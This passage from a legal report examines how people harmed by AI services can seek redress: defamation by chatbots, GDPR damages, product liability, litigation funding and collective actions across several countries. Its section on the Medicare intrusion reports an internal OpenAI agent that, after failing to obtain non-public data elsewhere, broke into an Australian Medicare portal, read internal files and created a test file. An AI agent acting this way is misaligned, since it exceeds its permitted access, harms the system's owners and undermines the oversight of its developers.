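Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and that users could check the links. The judges disagreed, because the summary had its own wording and structure and made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. They added that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, victims could be left with nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made those accusations. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

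The Munich ruling is not final. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as a search engine's own commercial communication. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article from the German law firm Grünecker, describes the Berlin approach as closer to how AI search works in practice. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling, which concerned reputation. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had already issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

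These German claimants wanted the statements to stop, which did not require them to show that the company was at fault. To get damages, a German claimant must prove fault, and individuals receive money for injured reputation only if the violation is serious.

The man in Lyon can use the Munich court's reasoning, which if anything fits a chatbot better than a search engine, because a chatbot often gives no sources. His main difficulty is time, since French defamation law generally gives a victim three months from publication to act, and he may not hear about the answer until after that. If he does sue in time, a court might award him a symbolic euro or perhaps a few thousand for a statement that only one acquaintance has read. Proof of a specific loss would raise the amount. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, for example, lost a concert in December 2025 after a Google AI summary wrongly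 described him as a sex offender.

In South Korea, a claimant must show that a factual statement damaged their reputation, that it reached or could spread to other people, and that the company was at least negligent. Courts often award a few million won (a few thousand US dollars) and can order measures to restore the claimant's reputation. A provider could argue that an answer to one user has not spread, but Korean courts sometimes accept that telling one person is enough if that person is likely to repeat it.

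American law is harder on claimants. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. The Munich court, by contrast, gave little weight to the possibility of users checking answers. Public figures in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is trying to prove this against Google, which failed to get his case dismissed in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his "sensational" theory of malice, which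 relies on incriminating statements that Google's own chatbot allegedly made about the company.

### Misuse of personal data

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress. The GDPR protects only human beings, so the publishers in Munich could not use it, but the man in Lyon can. The three-month limit on defamation claims should not apply to a genuine data-protection claim.

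The Court of Justice set out the basic test in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, and a man offended by its guess about him asked for €1,000. The Court held that a claimant must prove a violation, actual damage, and a causal link between them. But national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so even minor distress can count.

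Later cases concerned people who feared misuse of their data. After hackers published the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court ruled in 2023 that fear of misuse can itself be damage if it is well founded, and that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a German shop gave a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within about half an hour. The Court held that if nobody had read the papers, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical and the customer could not claim for it.

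The sums are generally small, since the Court has ruled that Article 82 exists to compensate people, not to punish companies. In a 2024 Latvian case, the Court accepted that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for Facebook users who had merely lost control of their data when outsiders collected it in bulk.

For the man in Lyon, the violation would be inaccurate data, and the damage would be his distress or a lost job. He would also want an order to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim. The GDPR gives him a right to have unlawfully processed data erased, but the Court held in *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) that the regulation does not provide a separate right to an order against future violations. National law can provide that right.

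South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act makes a company prove that it was not at fault. People whose data leaks can claim up to 3 million won (about $2,000) without proving the amount of their loss. Courts can award up to five times the loss if the company caused the leak deliberately or through gross negligence. Awards tend to be far below these limits. Victims of a large leak of credit-card data in 2014 received about 100,000 won (roughly $70) each, close to the German figure for Facebook users.

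### Physical and psychological injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

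The start date complicates matters for chatbots because companies update them constantly. A service on the market before that date remains subject to the 1985 directive, under which it was never entirely clear that software counted as a product. A substantial modification can bring the service under the new rules, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a particular model update was substantial.

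The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property and the loss of data, unless the victim used them only for work. It excludes purely financial loss, violations of privacy and discrimination. An equivalent law would therefore not help the subscriber in Seoul, and it would help the man in Lyon only if the false accusation made him ill and a doctor could confirm it.

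If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. OpenAI Ireland, which supplies ChatGPT to most Europeans, could plausibly count as an importer. A start-up in Austin that sells an app through its own website may have neither, and the victim would then have to sue the start-up itself. No contract can exclude or limit liability under the Directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect.

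Companies hold most of the evidence about why an AI system behaved as it did. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of injury, which gives victims an indirect way to use the AI Act. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

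How much a victim receives still depends on national law. German courts start from about €10,000 for a close relative's grief, not counting compensation for lost financial support. Judges in Seoul use a baseline of 100 million won (about $70,000) for the suffering caused by a death in a traffic or workplace accident. South Korea's Product Liability Act relaxes the burden of proof, but it defines a product as a movable object. That probably excludes an online chatbot, so a Korean victim would have to prove negligence.

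Negligence claims raise the question of whether the provider owed the victim a duty. In Florida, a woman sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the European rules, the dispute would be about whether the chatbot was safe enough. OpenAI could not reduce its liability just because someone else had also contributed to the damage, but it could still argue that the gunman's decision was the only real cause.

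### Reliance on wrong advice

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says he put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung.

If this happened to someone in France, the Product Liability Directive would cover the injury, but perhaps not the advice, because information is not a product according to its preamble. The Court of Justice reached the same result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did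 not make the newspaper a defective product.

A provider will cite *Krone*. The victim can reply that a newspaper only delivers an article, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a tendency to give dangerous ones is a defect in the software. This seems the better argument, particularly if the provider could have prevented such answers with a safeguard. But judges could reasonably disagree until the Court of Justice settles the point.

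Someone who loses only money, for example by following bad tax advice, cannot use the Directive. If they have a contract, they can argue that the service fell below what a consumer could reasonably expect, but the company will point to its warnings that answers may be wrong. Without a contract, the result depends on the country. French law compensates financial loss caused by any fault, while German law usually does so only if the defendant violated a specific right or a protective statute, or caused the loss intentionally. Korean law is closer to French law, but a Korean court can reduce the award if the claimant should have checked the answer.

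English law requires that the adviser assumed responsibility for the advice and that relying on it was reasonable. A shop's chatbot answering questions about the shop's own refunds might meet that test, but a general-purpose chatbot with a prominent warning rarely would. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts and regulators have been making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy, as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada. Wrong advice is therefore one of the few harms for which a customer is clearly better off dealing with a local deployer than directly with the foreign provider.

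### The Medicare intrusion

An incident in Australia is a hard case for these rules because it involved serious misconduct by an AI system but may have caused no individual loss. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

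OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records ...".

If that is right, Medicare patients have nothing to claim for. In June 2025, Australia introduced a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving damage. But the defendant must have intruded on the claimant's private space or misused information about them, and this portal held statistics. The invasion must also have been intentional or reckless, not just careless, and it is uncertain how a court would apply this requirement to a company whose software broke in without anyone telling it to.

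European patients would not do much better on the same facts. If the agent reached no personal data, their GDPR rights were not violated, and a worry that it might have resembles the hypothetical risk in *MediaMarktSaturn*. If the agent had copied medical records, a well-founded fear of misuse could justify compensation. Patients could then also sue the agency that held the records, as in the Bulgarian case, and the agency would have to prove that its security was adequate.

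Services Australia is the clearest victim because it had to investigate the intrusion and secure its system. It could try to recover the cost of that work. Patients depend largely on OpenAI's account of what its agent did. Anyone who suspected the account was wrong would need evidence from OpenAI or the government even to establish they had a claim.

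## Lawyers' fees, contingency fees and litigation funding

An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than many people lose through an AI service, so whether a claim goes ahead often depends on who pays the lawyer. The claimant can pay, but sometimes the lawyer, an investor, the state or the losing company bears the cost.

### Who can pay for a claim

A contingency fee is a lawyer's fee that the client owes only if the claim succeeds, usually a share of the money recovered. "Success fee" is a broader term for any payment that depends on winning, including a bonus on top of an ordinary fee. With such a bonus, the client still needs money at the start and still pays something if the claim fails.

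In third-party funding, an investor not otherwise involved in the dispute pays for the case in return for part of the winnings, and normally gets nothing if the case fails. The *Review of Litigation Funding* (2025) by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, distinguishes this from contingency fees, where the claimant's own lawyer takes the risk. Few law firms can work unpaid for the years that a large group claim takes, so these claims tend to need an investor.

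Legal aid is public money that helps people with low incomes pay for legal services, usually on condition that their claim has a reasonable chance of success. British governments have reduced its scope since the 1990s. The Council concluded that paying for large group claims through legal aid would take more money than the civil legal aid fund has ever had. In Japan, legal aid is mainly a loan that the client repays in instalments.

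Under a loser-pays rule, the losing side has to pay some or all of the winner's legal costs. This helps people with strong claims against a company, but those who lose may owe the company's legal fees as well as their own. A "no win, no fee" agreement covers only the fees of the client's own lawyer. Thousands of British homeowners signed such agreements with SSB Group, a law firm in Sheffield, over faulty wall insulation. After the firm collapsed in 2024, many received demands for the other side's costs, which they had believed insurance would cover.

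### The rules in eight countries

| Country | Can lawyers charge a share of the recovery? | Who pays the winner's lawyer? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, often about a third | The winner, unless a statute or contract says otherwise |
| South Korea | Yes, in civil cases | The loser, up to a fixed scale |
| UK (England and Wales) | Yes, up to 50% in most civil claims and 25% for personal injury | The loser pays much of it, but rarely in small claims |
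| Germany | For money claims up to €2,000, and in some other cases | The loser, at statutory rates |
| France | Only on top of a basic fee | The loser pays what the judge thinks fair |
| Japan | Yes, usually on top of an initial fee | The winner, with a partial exception for wrongs outside contract |
| Canada | Yes | The loser pays part in most provinces |
| Australia | Only in class actions in the state of Victoria | The loser pays much of it |

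In American class actions, judges review the lawyers' share of the recovery and often approve about a quarter. Some American consumer statutes require a losing company to pay the claimant's lawyer, which can make a small claim worth bringing. A foreign subscriber would first have to show that the statute protects her.

A Korean lawyer usually charges an initial fee, often a few million won (a few thousand dollars), plus a success fee. The loser contributes to the winner's legal fees according to a scale set by the Supreme Court of Korea. For claims up to 3 million won, the loser owes up to 300,000 won, or about $200. If the subscriber in Seoul sued over $20 and lost, she could owe the company ten times what she had tried to recover, although the judge can reduce an unfair amount. If she hired a lawyer and won, she would still pay most of the bill herself, because the same scale limits what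 she could recover from the company.

Korea also offers some evidence of the effects of banning success fees. In July 2015 its Supreme Court declared them void in criminal cases, as contrary to good morals and social order. Lawyers responded by charging more upfront or splitting their fees into stages, and some secretly agreed success fees anyway, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Retainer Demands, Split Contracts*. In January 2026 an appeal panel in Seoul became the first lower court to depart from the ruling. Korean Law Demystified!'s *Korea’s Blanket Ban on Criminal Contingency Fees Is Making Things Worse* (2026) reports that a third court had challenged it by August, by which time the January case had gone to the Supreme Court. The ban never covered civil claims, but its effects suggest that a similar ban in civil cases would hurt people without savings most.

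Before October 2021, German lawyers could charge a contingency fee only if the client would otherwise have been deterred from pursuing the claim. They can now do so for any money claim of up to €2,000, which covers most disputes over a chatbot subscription. But they cannot promise to pay the other side's costs in an ordinary lawsuit. Even for a claim of €20, the two sides' legal fees and the court fee can total several hundred euros, and the loser pays them all. Registered debt-collection companies have more freedom. Flightright, for example, pursues airlines for compensation in return for a share and bears the costs if the claim fails. A similar company could recover wrongful subscription charges if enough customers had the same complaint.

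The man in Lyon would need some money to hire a lawyer, because French law bans fees that depend entirely on the result. If he won, the judge could order the company to contribute to his fees, taking account of fairness and what the company can afford. His compensation might be only a few thousand euros, so a low contribution could leave him with very little. Legal aid would help if his income were low enough. He could also complain through an organisation such as noyb, which took Holmen's case in Norway.

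A Japanese claimant who wins normally still pays her own lawyer. In tort cases, judges commonly add about 10% to the damages for legal fees. Someone defamed by a chatbot could benefit from this, but a subscriber claiming a refund usually could not.

In Canada, public bodies sometimes take on the financial risk of a lawsuit. Ontario's Class Proceedings Fund can pay for experts in a class action and cover the defendant's legal costs if the case fails, in return for 10% of any award or settlement. The Civil Justice Council suggested that Britain consider a similar fund.

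### *PACCAR* and British funding agreements

Britain's rules on investors who fund litigation have been uncertain since the UK Supreme Court's 2023 judgment in *R (on the application of PACCAR Inc) v Competition Appeal Tribunal*. The European Commission had found in 2016 that five groups of truck manufacturers, including DAF, broke competition law. Two organisations then sought permission to bring collective claims for truck buyers, funded by investors whose maximum return depended on a share of the damages. According to the judgment, DAF objected that the funding contracts were "damages-based agreements", the British legal term for contingency fees that take a percentage of the damages. The contracts did not meet the statutory requirements for such agreements, so DAF argued that they were unenforceable.

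The specialist Competition Appeal Tribunal and the Divisional Court rejected the argument, but the Supreme Court accepted it by four to one, with Lady Rose dissenting, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Supreme Court holds litigation funding agreements to be unenforceable in landmark ruling* (2023). Redrafting could not make a percentage-based funding agreement enforceable in an opt-out competition claim, because the law bans damages-based agreements in those claims altogether.

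Investors rewrote their contracts to claim a multiple of their investment. Solicitors Journal's *Litigation funding after PACCAR* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld such contracts in 2025. The change may have made things worse for claimants, because an investor entitled to three times its investment earns more when the case costs more, while a percentage would tie its earnings to what the claimants recover. *Swifter and Simpler* (2026), by BCLP, a law firm that advises businesses, describes this as a common complaint. Some respondents also told the Civil Justice Council that the new contracts left claimants with less.

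In June 2025 the Council recommended legislation to reverse *PACCAR* for both past and future agreements. That December the government promised a law, but only for future agreements (Muscutt 2026, *Legislation to reverse PACCAR when parliamentary time permits*). Its legislative programme of May 2026 contained no such bill. In September a justice minister, Lord Lemos, told the House of Lords that the government was still looking for "a new legislative vehicle" (Rose 2026, *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*).

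In July 2026, the business department opened a separate consultation on letting lawyers charge a percentage of damages in opt-out competition claims. Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions* reports that the department cited Victoria, which has allowed such fees in class actions since 2020. The department found that "funding rates have decreased and claimants have received superior returns" there. The proposal would not help someone whom an AI company had overcharged without breaking competition law, because the opt-out procedure covers only competition claims. A law reversing *PACCAR* could help more widely, because it would also apply to funding agreements for other kinds of claim.

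### The European Union leaves funding to its members

The European Parliament asked for EU legislation on litigation funding in September 2022. In response, the Commission promised a study of national rules, which it published in March 2025, according to its *Third-Party Litigation Funding (TPLF)* (2025). On 18 November 2025 the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said the Commission planned no new legislation and would monitor how the EU's directive on representative actions worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *No EU legislation on third-party litigation funding* (2025). An expert forum had advised the Commission that there was "no demonstrated need for action at the EU level". McCann FitzGerald's *EU Hits Pause on Third‑Party Litigation Funding* notes that the forum left open the possibility of reassessing this later.

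Business groups continued to press for rules on litigation funding. BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement on Third Party Litigation Funding* (2026) criticises confidential deals in which hedge funds and other investors take a significant portion of the compensation.

National law currently determines whether an investor can fund a claim. This matters to people with claims against OpenAI because its European company is in Ireland, which generally prohibits third-party funding. Matheson's *Third Party Litigation Funding* adds that only non-profit organisations can bring representative actions there, so the ban may prevent them from using the procedure at all. These organisations therefore have a reason to sue in another member state if its courts have jurisdiction.

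### How many claimants make a case worth bringing

A simple calculation shows when a lawyer can afford to take a group claim. Suppose the lawyer receives a share *f* of the money recovered, the claim has a chance *p* of success, each client has lost *d*, and the case costs *C* to run. With *n* clients, the lawyer can expect to earn *f × p × d × n* on average. The lawyer breaks even when this equals the cost:

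*n = C / (f × p × d)*

A lawyer who takes a 30% share and has an even chance of recovering each client's $20 loss earns $3 per client on average (0.3 × 0.5 × $20). If the case costs $3 million, it needs a million clients to break even. If only 2% of the people affected sign up, the company must have overcharged 50 million people to reach that number, but one million are enough if the law includes everyone affected unless they opt out.

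If each client lost $500, each is worth $75 to the lawyer. The case then needs 40,000 clients, which means two million affected people if the same share sign up. In both examples the total at stake is $20 million, so one badly injured client with a $20 million claim would be worth as much to the lawyer as a million overcharged subscribers. This helps to explain why the Tumbler Ridge families can find lawyers and the subscriber in Seoul cannot.

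A loser-pays rule adds the risk of paying the company's costs, *K*, which the lawyer or an investor usually has to cover because few people would join otherwise. The break-even point becomes:

*n = (C + (1 − p) × K) / (f × p × d)*

If the company also spends $3 million, the case needs 1.5 million clients who lost $20 each. But this formula leaves out that, under the same rule, the company reimburses the claimants' costs if they win. If it reimburses them in full and the money goes to whoever paid for the case, then at even odds the expected reimbursement offsets the expected liability for the company's costs, and the case again needs one million clients. The amount at risk still doubles, from $3 million to $6 million.

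Companies often spend more than claimants. Some respondents told the Civil Justice Council that the usual ratio is about three to one. If the company's costs are $9 million, the number rises to two million even when winners recover all their own costs.

| Costs rule | Clients needed at $20 each | People affected, if 2% sign up | Clients needed at $500 each | People affected, if 2% sign up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
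| Each side pays its own | 1 million | 50 million | 40,000 | 2 million |
| Loser pays; company spends $3 million; winner recovers nothing | 1.5 million | 75 million | 60,000 | 3 million |
| Loser pays; company spends $3 million; winner recovers everything | 1 million | 50 million | 40,000 | 2 million |
| Loser pays; company spends $9 million; winner recovers everything | 2 million | 100 million | 80,000 | 4 million |

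All these figures assume that an extra client costs the lawyer nothing. In practice, someone has to advertise, check each person's identity and payment records, and send out the money. If that costs $3 per person, a $20 claim never breaks even, however many people join, while for a $500 claim the expense hardly matters.

In practice, investors look for claims worth much more than the break-even amount. Claimants in British opt-out competition cases often budget £20 million or more, Legal Futures reports, and respondents told the government that a claim must be worth about £500 million to attract an investor. On the assumptions above, £20 million in costs would require only £133 million at stake. Investors have reason to want more, since they seek a profit, wait years for it, and know that cases may settle for a fraction of the original claim. In *Merricks v Mastercard*, a claim that began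 at about £14 billion settled for £200 million. At $20 (roughly £15) each, a £500 million claim would need about 33 million people, nearly half the UK population.

### Do these arrangements encourage weak claims?

Businesses object that anyone who takes a share of the winnings will back weak claims if the sums are large enough. The arithmetic partly supports them. An opt-out claim for 50 million people who each lost $20 puts $1 billion at stake. A lawyer who spends $3 million and is entitled to 30% would break even on average with a 1% chance of winning. If the lawyer also had to pay another $3 million after losing, the break-even chance would rise to only about 2%. Judges would probably cut a fee of $300 million, but even a much smaller fee could make an unlikely claim worth bringing. A company may also settle a bad claim because defending it would cost more, a possibility that worried the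 Civil Justice Council.

The Council nevertheless found little evidence that funding had caused a wave of weak claims in England and Wales. The cases it examined, which critics had cited, included *Lloyd v Google*, over the tracking of iPhone users, which succeeded in the Court of Appeal but failed in the Supreme Court. Another, against the telephone company BT, survived an early attempt to have it thrown out but lost at trial. Only a claim against British Airways gave the critics some support, and the claimant's employer, rather than an established investor, seems to have funded it. Some respondents told the Council they knew of hundreds of other weak claims against companies, but they gave no details.

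Investors choose cases by expected profit, and a very large claim can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. So although investors accept only 3–5% of the cases offered to them, as defenders of funding point out, the cases they accept may still be weak. Judges therefore need to screen claims. The British government wants the Competition Appeal Tribunal to examine a claim's merits, costs and benefits more closely before letting it proceed.

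American litigation gives its critics weaker evidence about other countries. The Council noted that the United States has juries, broad demands for documents and no general loser-pays rule, which could encourage weak claims even without investors. Some of the companies pressing for change there are potential defendants. Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* reports that Anthropic joined Amazon, Walmart and others in asking the federal judiciary to require more disclosure about funding. Disclosure can help judges, who need to know whether an investor controls a case, but it could also show a company how long its opponents can afford to continue.

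### Where the money goes

The evidence that lawyers and investors take too much is stronger. In *Gutmann*, a British class action over train fares, passengers received about £216,000 from one settlement while more than £10 million went to others, according to BCLP. Fewer than 1% of eligible passengers took part. This was the first settlement under the British opt-out procedure to pay individuals, so it may not be typical. It is still a discouraging start for a system that had more than 750 million class members by the end of 2025, according to Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026). That total exceeds the population because one person can belong to many classes.

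Firms that sign up individual clients have caused problems too. In December 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that a rush of claims over car loans, backed by hundreds of millions of pounds in outside funding, had exposed significant weaknesses in law firms and claims companies (Rose, 2026, *FCA exposes fragility of claims firms backed by "opaque" funding*). The previous month, campaigners in Parliament called for a ban on the phrase "no win, no fee" in advertising (Hilborne, 2026, *Campaign for ‘no win, no fee’ ban points finger at funding too*). Clearer warnings about the other side's costs would address the SSB clients' problem more directly than banning the phrase.

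The main reply to these objections is that the claims would not be brought without the funding. In the Council's view, the alternative to reduced damages in a small-value mass claim is no damages. Defenders of litigation funding often cite the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran British post offices. With an investor's money, 555 claimants sued the Post Office and settled for £57.75 million in 2019. About £46 million went on legal and funding costs, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each, far less than many had lost. But the judgments they won exposed the faults in the software and helped to overturn convictions, and the government later paid much more in compensation.

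That argument justifies funding for cases like the Post Office litigation, where the claimants had suffered serious losses and the judgments had value beyond the money. It is less convincing for a claim like *Gutmann*, which cost far more than it delivered to passengers. For mass claims over small losses, the Council recommended that the government consider schemes in which a regulator arranges compensation without a lawsuit. Such schemes could compensate people who lost $20 each without first needing a million claimants.

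## Collective redress: class actions and representative actions

Collective redress is any procedure that decides or settles many people's claims together. If a chatbot company overcharges a million subscribers by $20 each, one case can establish that the charge was unlawful, and the subscribers can share the cost of proving it. Procedures differ mainly in who can bring the case, what the court can order, and whether people have to sign up to be included.

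### Four ways to combine claims

In a class action, one harmed person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. The United States, Canada and Australia use this model. The lead claimant may have only $20 at stake, so the lawyers tend to run the case.

In a representative action, which is more common in Europe, the claimant is an organisation, such as a consumer association, that has lost nothing itself. The law usually sets conditions on the organisation's independence and finances, because no injured client supervises the lawyers.

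People can also transfer their claims to a company, which sues as the owner of all of them and keeps a share of the proceeds. In *ASG 2* (2025), 32 sawmills had assigned their claims to one company, which accused the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia of fixing timber prices. The EU's Court of Justice held that a country cannot ban such assignments if it offers no other way to combine the claims and suing individually would be impossible or excessively difficult. The ruling covers only competition claims. Under *Schrems*, a company suing on consumers' assigned claims cannot use the rule that lets consumers sue at home.

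Finally, some laws let an organisation seek only an order to stop the practice. Such an order would prevent the chatbot company from overcharging anyone else, but the million subscribers would not get their money back.

### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in case covers only people who sign up, while an opt-out case covers everyone affected who does not leave. If 2% of the million subscribers signed up, the company would face a claim for $400,000 instead of $20 million.

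An opt-out case binds even people who have never heard of it, so if it fails, they lose the right to sue. That hardly matters to someone who lost $20, but someone with a large loss may do better to opt out and sue alone. Courts often apply opt-in rules to people who live abroad, so a Dutch case would not automatically include a subscriber in Seoul.

| Country | Who can claim money for a group of consumers? | Whom does the case cover? |
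|---|---|---|
| United States | A member of the class | Everyone who does not opt out |
| Canada | A member of the class (in Quebec, also some associations) | Generally everyone who does not opt out |
| Australia | A member of a group of at least seven | Everyone who does not opt out |
| Netherlands | A non-profit foundation or association | Residents who do not opt out; people abroad who opt in |
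| Germany | An approved consumer association | People who register |
| France | An approved association | People who join |
| Japan | A few approved organisations | People who join after the organisation has won on liability |
| UK | In competition cases, a representative whom the tribunal approves | Often all UK residents who do not opt out; in most other cases, people who sign up |
| South Korea | Nobody, except in securities cases | Not applicable |

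### The EU's Representative Actions Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) requires every member state to let approved organisations, called qualified entities, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, have at least a year's public record of protecting consumers, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. Each state sets its own conditions for domestic cases. noyb, the privacy organisation that took up Holmen's complaint, became a qualified entity in Austria and Ireland in late 2024.

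A qualified entity can ask for an order to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless, and consumers do not have to sign up. It can also ask for redress, such as compensation, a refund or a price reduction. Each state chooses between opt-in and opt-out for its own residents, but people who live elsewhere must opt in. The court can award only remedies that EU or national law already provides.

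That last limit weakens the directive's link to the AI Act. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the directive's annex of laws that qualified entities can enforce. A consumer association could therefore sue a provider whose chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and could get a court order to stop the violation. But the AI Act gives users no right to compensation, so a claim for money would need another basis, such as the law on misleading commercial practices.

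The list also includes the GDPR, which is more useful to the man in Lyon. The directive's preamble counts people as consumers if a company processes their data, so he would not need a subscription. An organisation could seek an order against a provider that keeps producing false statements about people. Winning compensation for all of them together would be harder, because the false statements and the damage they cause differ from person to person.

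In June 2026 Spain was the only member state that had not fully implemented the directive, according to *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. The Spanish parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments 49 times. Implementation had led to only a limited number of claims by November 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). In *Implementation of the Representative Actions Directive across the European Union*, Azar-Baud (2025) questions whether the national laws will change much. Better figures should follow, since the directive requires member states to start reporting on concluded cases by 26 June 2027.

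European consumer organisations sue over small charges. BEUC reports that a Greek member, EKPIZO, is suing Alpha Bank for moving customers from free accounts to a package that costs €0.80 a month. In Italy, Movimento Consumatori persuaded the Court of Rome that several of Netflix's price increases were unlawful because the contract gave no justified reason for them. The organisation estimates that a premium subscriber who stayed throughout could recover about €500. The same argument could work against a chatbot company that raised its monthly fee under a vague term.

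It is less certain whether these procedures reach companies with no base in the EU. Italy's Supreme Court is considering whether Italian courts can hear a collective action against a cruise company from outside the EU that sells in Italy through closely linked local companies. An American AI start-up with no local affiliate would have a stronger objection to jurisdiction.

### The Dutch procedure

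The Netherlands is popular with claimants because of its law on mass damages, the WAMCA, which took effect in January 2020. The law lets a non-profit foundation claim damages for everyone affected in the country.

The foundation must first try to settle. If that fails, it files the claim and publishes it in a central register, and other organisations normally have three months to bring competing claims over the same events. For example, on 9 June 2026 a foundation called SOMI sued Snapchat, which has more than 6 million Dutch users, and asked for up to €1,000 each. By early September another foundation, SMC, had filed its own claim for €425 to €1,850 per person (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Snapchat sued over addictive design in mass claim*).

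The court then checks whether the foundation is well run, can pay for the case and controls it independently of its funders. The claim must also have a close enough connection with the Netherlands. If several foundations qualify, the judge appoints one as the exclusive representative. Dutch residents get at least a month to opt out, and a second chance if the parties settle.

These checks take a long time. The foundation SOMI filed a case against X in August 2024 over data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech (SOMI, 2026). In May 2026 the Amsterdam court asked for more evidence about SOMI's finances and its funders' influence. It let the case proceed in October, 26 months after the filing, but had not yet considered whether X had done anything wrong.

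A dispute over which Dutch court should hear a case can add further delay. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-34/24* (2025), two foundations had sued Apple in Amsterdam, alleging that its commission on App Store purchases was excessive. It was unclear whether the Amsterdam court could also hear claims on behalf of customers living elsewhere in the Netherlands, and the Court of Justice took almost two years to rule that it could. *Dutch WAMCA Class Action*, an article by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, explains that the Court treated the Dutch App Store as a virtual space covering the whole country and noted that the foundations were exercising their own right to defend users not yet identified by name.

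Without that ruling, a foundation might have had to split one claim among several district courts. But Apple runs a separate App Store for the Netherlands. A chatbot provider with the same website for everyone could argue that it has created no Dutch virtual space. The foundation could point in reply to Dutch-language advertising or a Dutch price list.

### South Korea's unfinished reform

South Korea has allowed class actions for damages since 2005, but only for investors who lose money on securities. In other consumer disputes, a qualified organisation can bring a group suit, but it can seek only an order to stop the unlawful conduct. The same limit applies to group suits over personal data, and the organisation must try collective mediation first. A group suit could therefore stop a provider from charging Koreans after they cancel, but it could not recover what they had already been charged.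 To recover money, people have to join an ordinary lawsuit as named claimants.

Two large data leaks in 2025, at the telephone company SK Telecom and the online retailer Coupang, put pressure on lawmakers to change this. The Coupang leak affected 33.7 million customers. In July 2026, a mediation committee decided that the company should pay 100,000 won each to 50 people who had applied together, or about $3,500 in total (Jung, 2026, *Coupang ordered to pay data leak victims $70 each*). The same payment to everyone affected would cost Coupang about $2.4 billion.

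At a forum in the National Assembly in February 2026, supporters of reform argued that if some victims win, all of them should be compensated, according to Financial News' *Calls Grow for Introducing Collective Action System Amid Successive Data Breaches* (2026). A parliamentary committee held a hearing on 22 April. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Case Could Be Included Depending on Retroactive Application* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on the need for class actions but not on their scope. The ruling party wanted an opt-out procedure for every type of damage. If the law applied to past events, Coupang's customers could use it.

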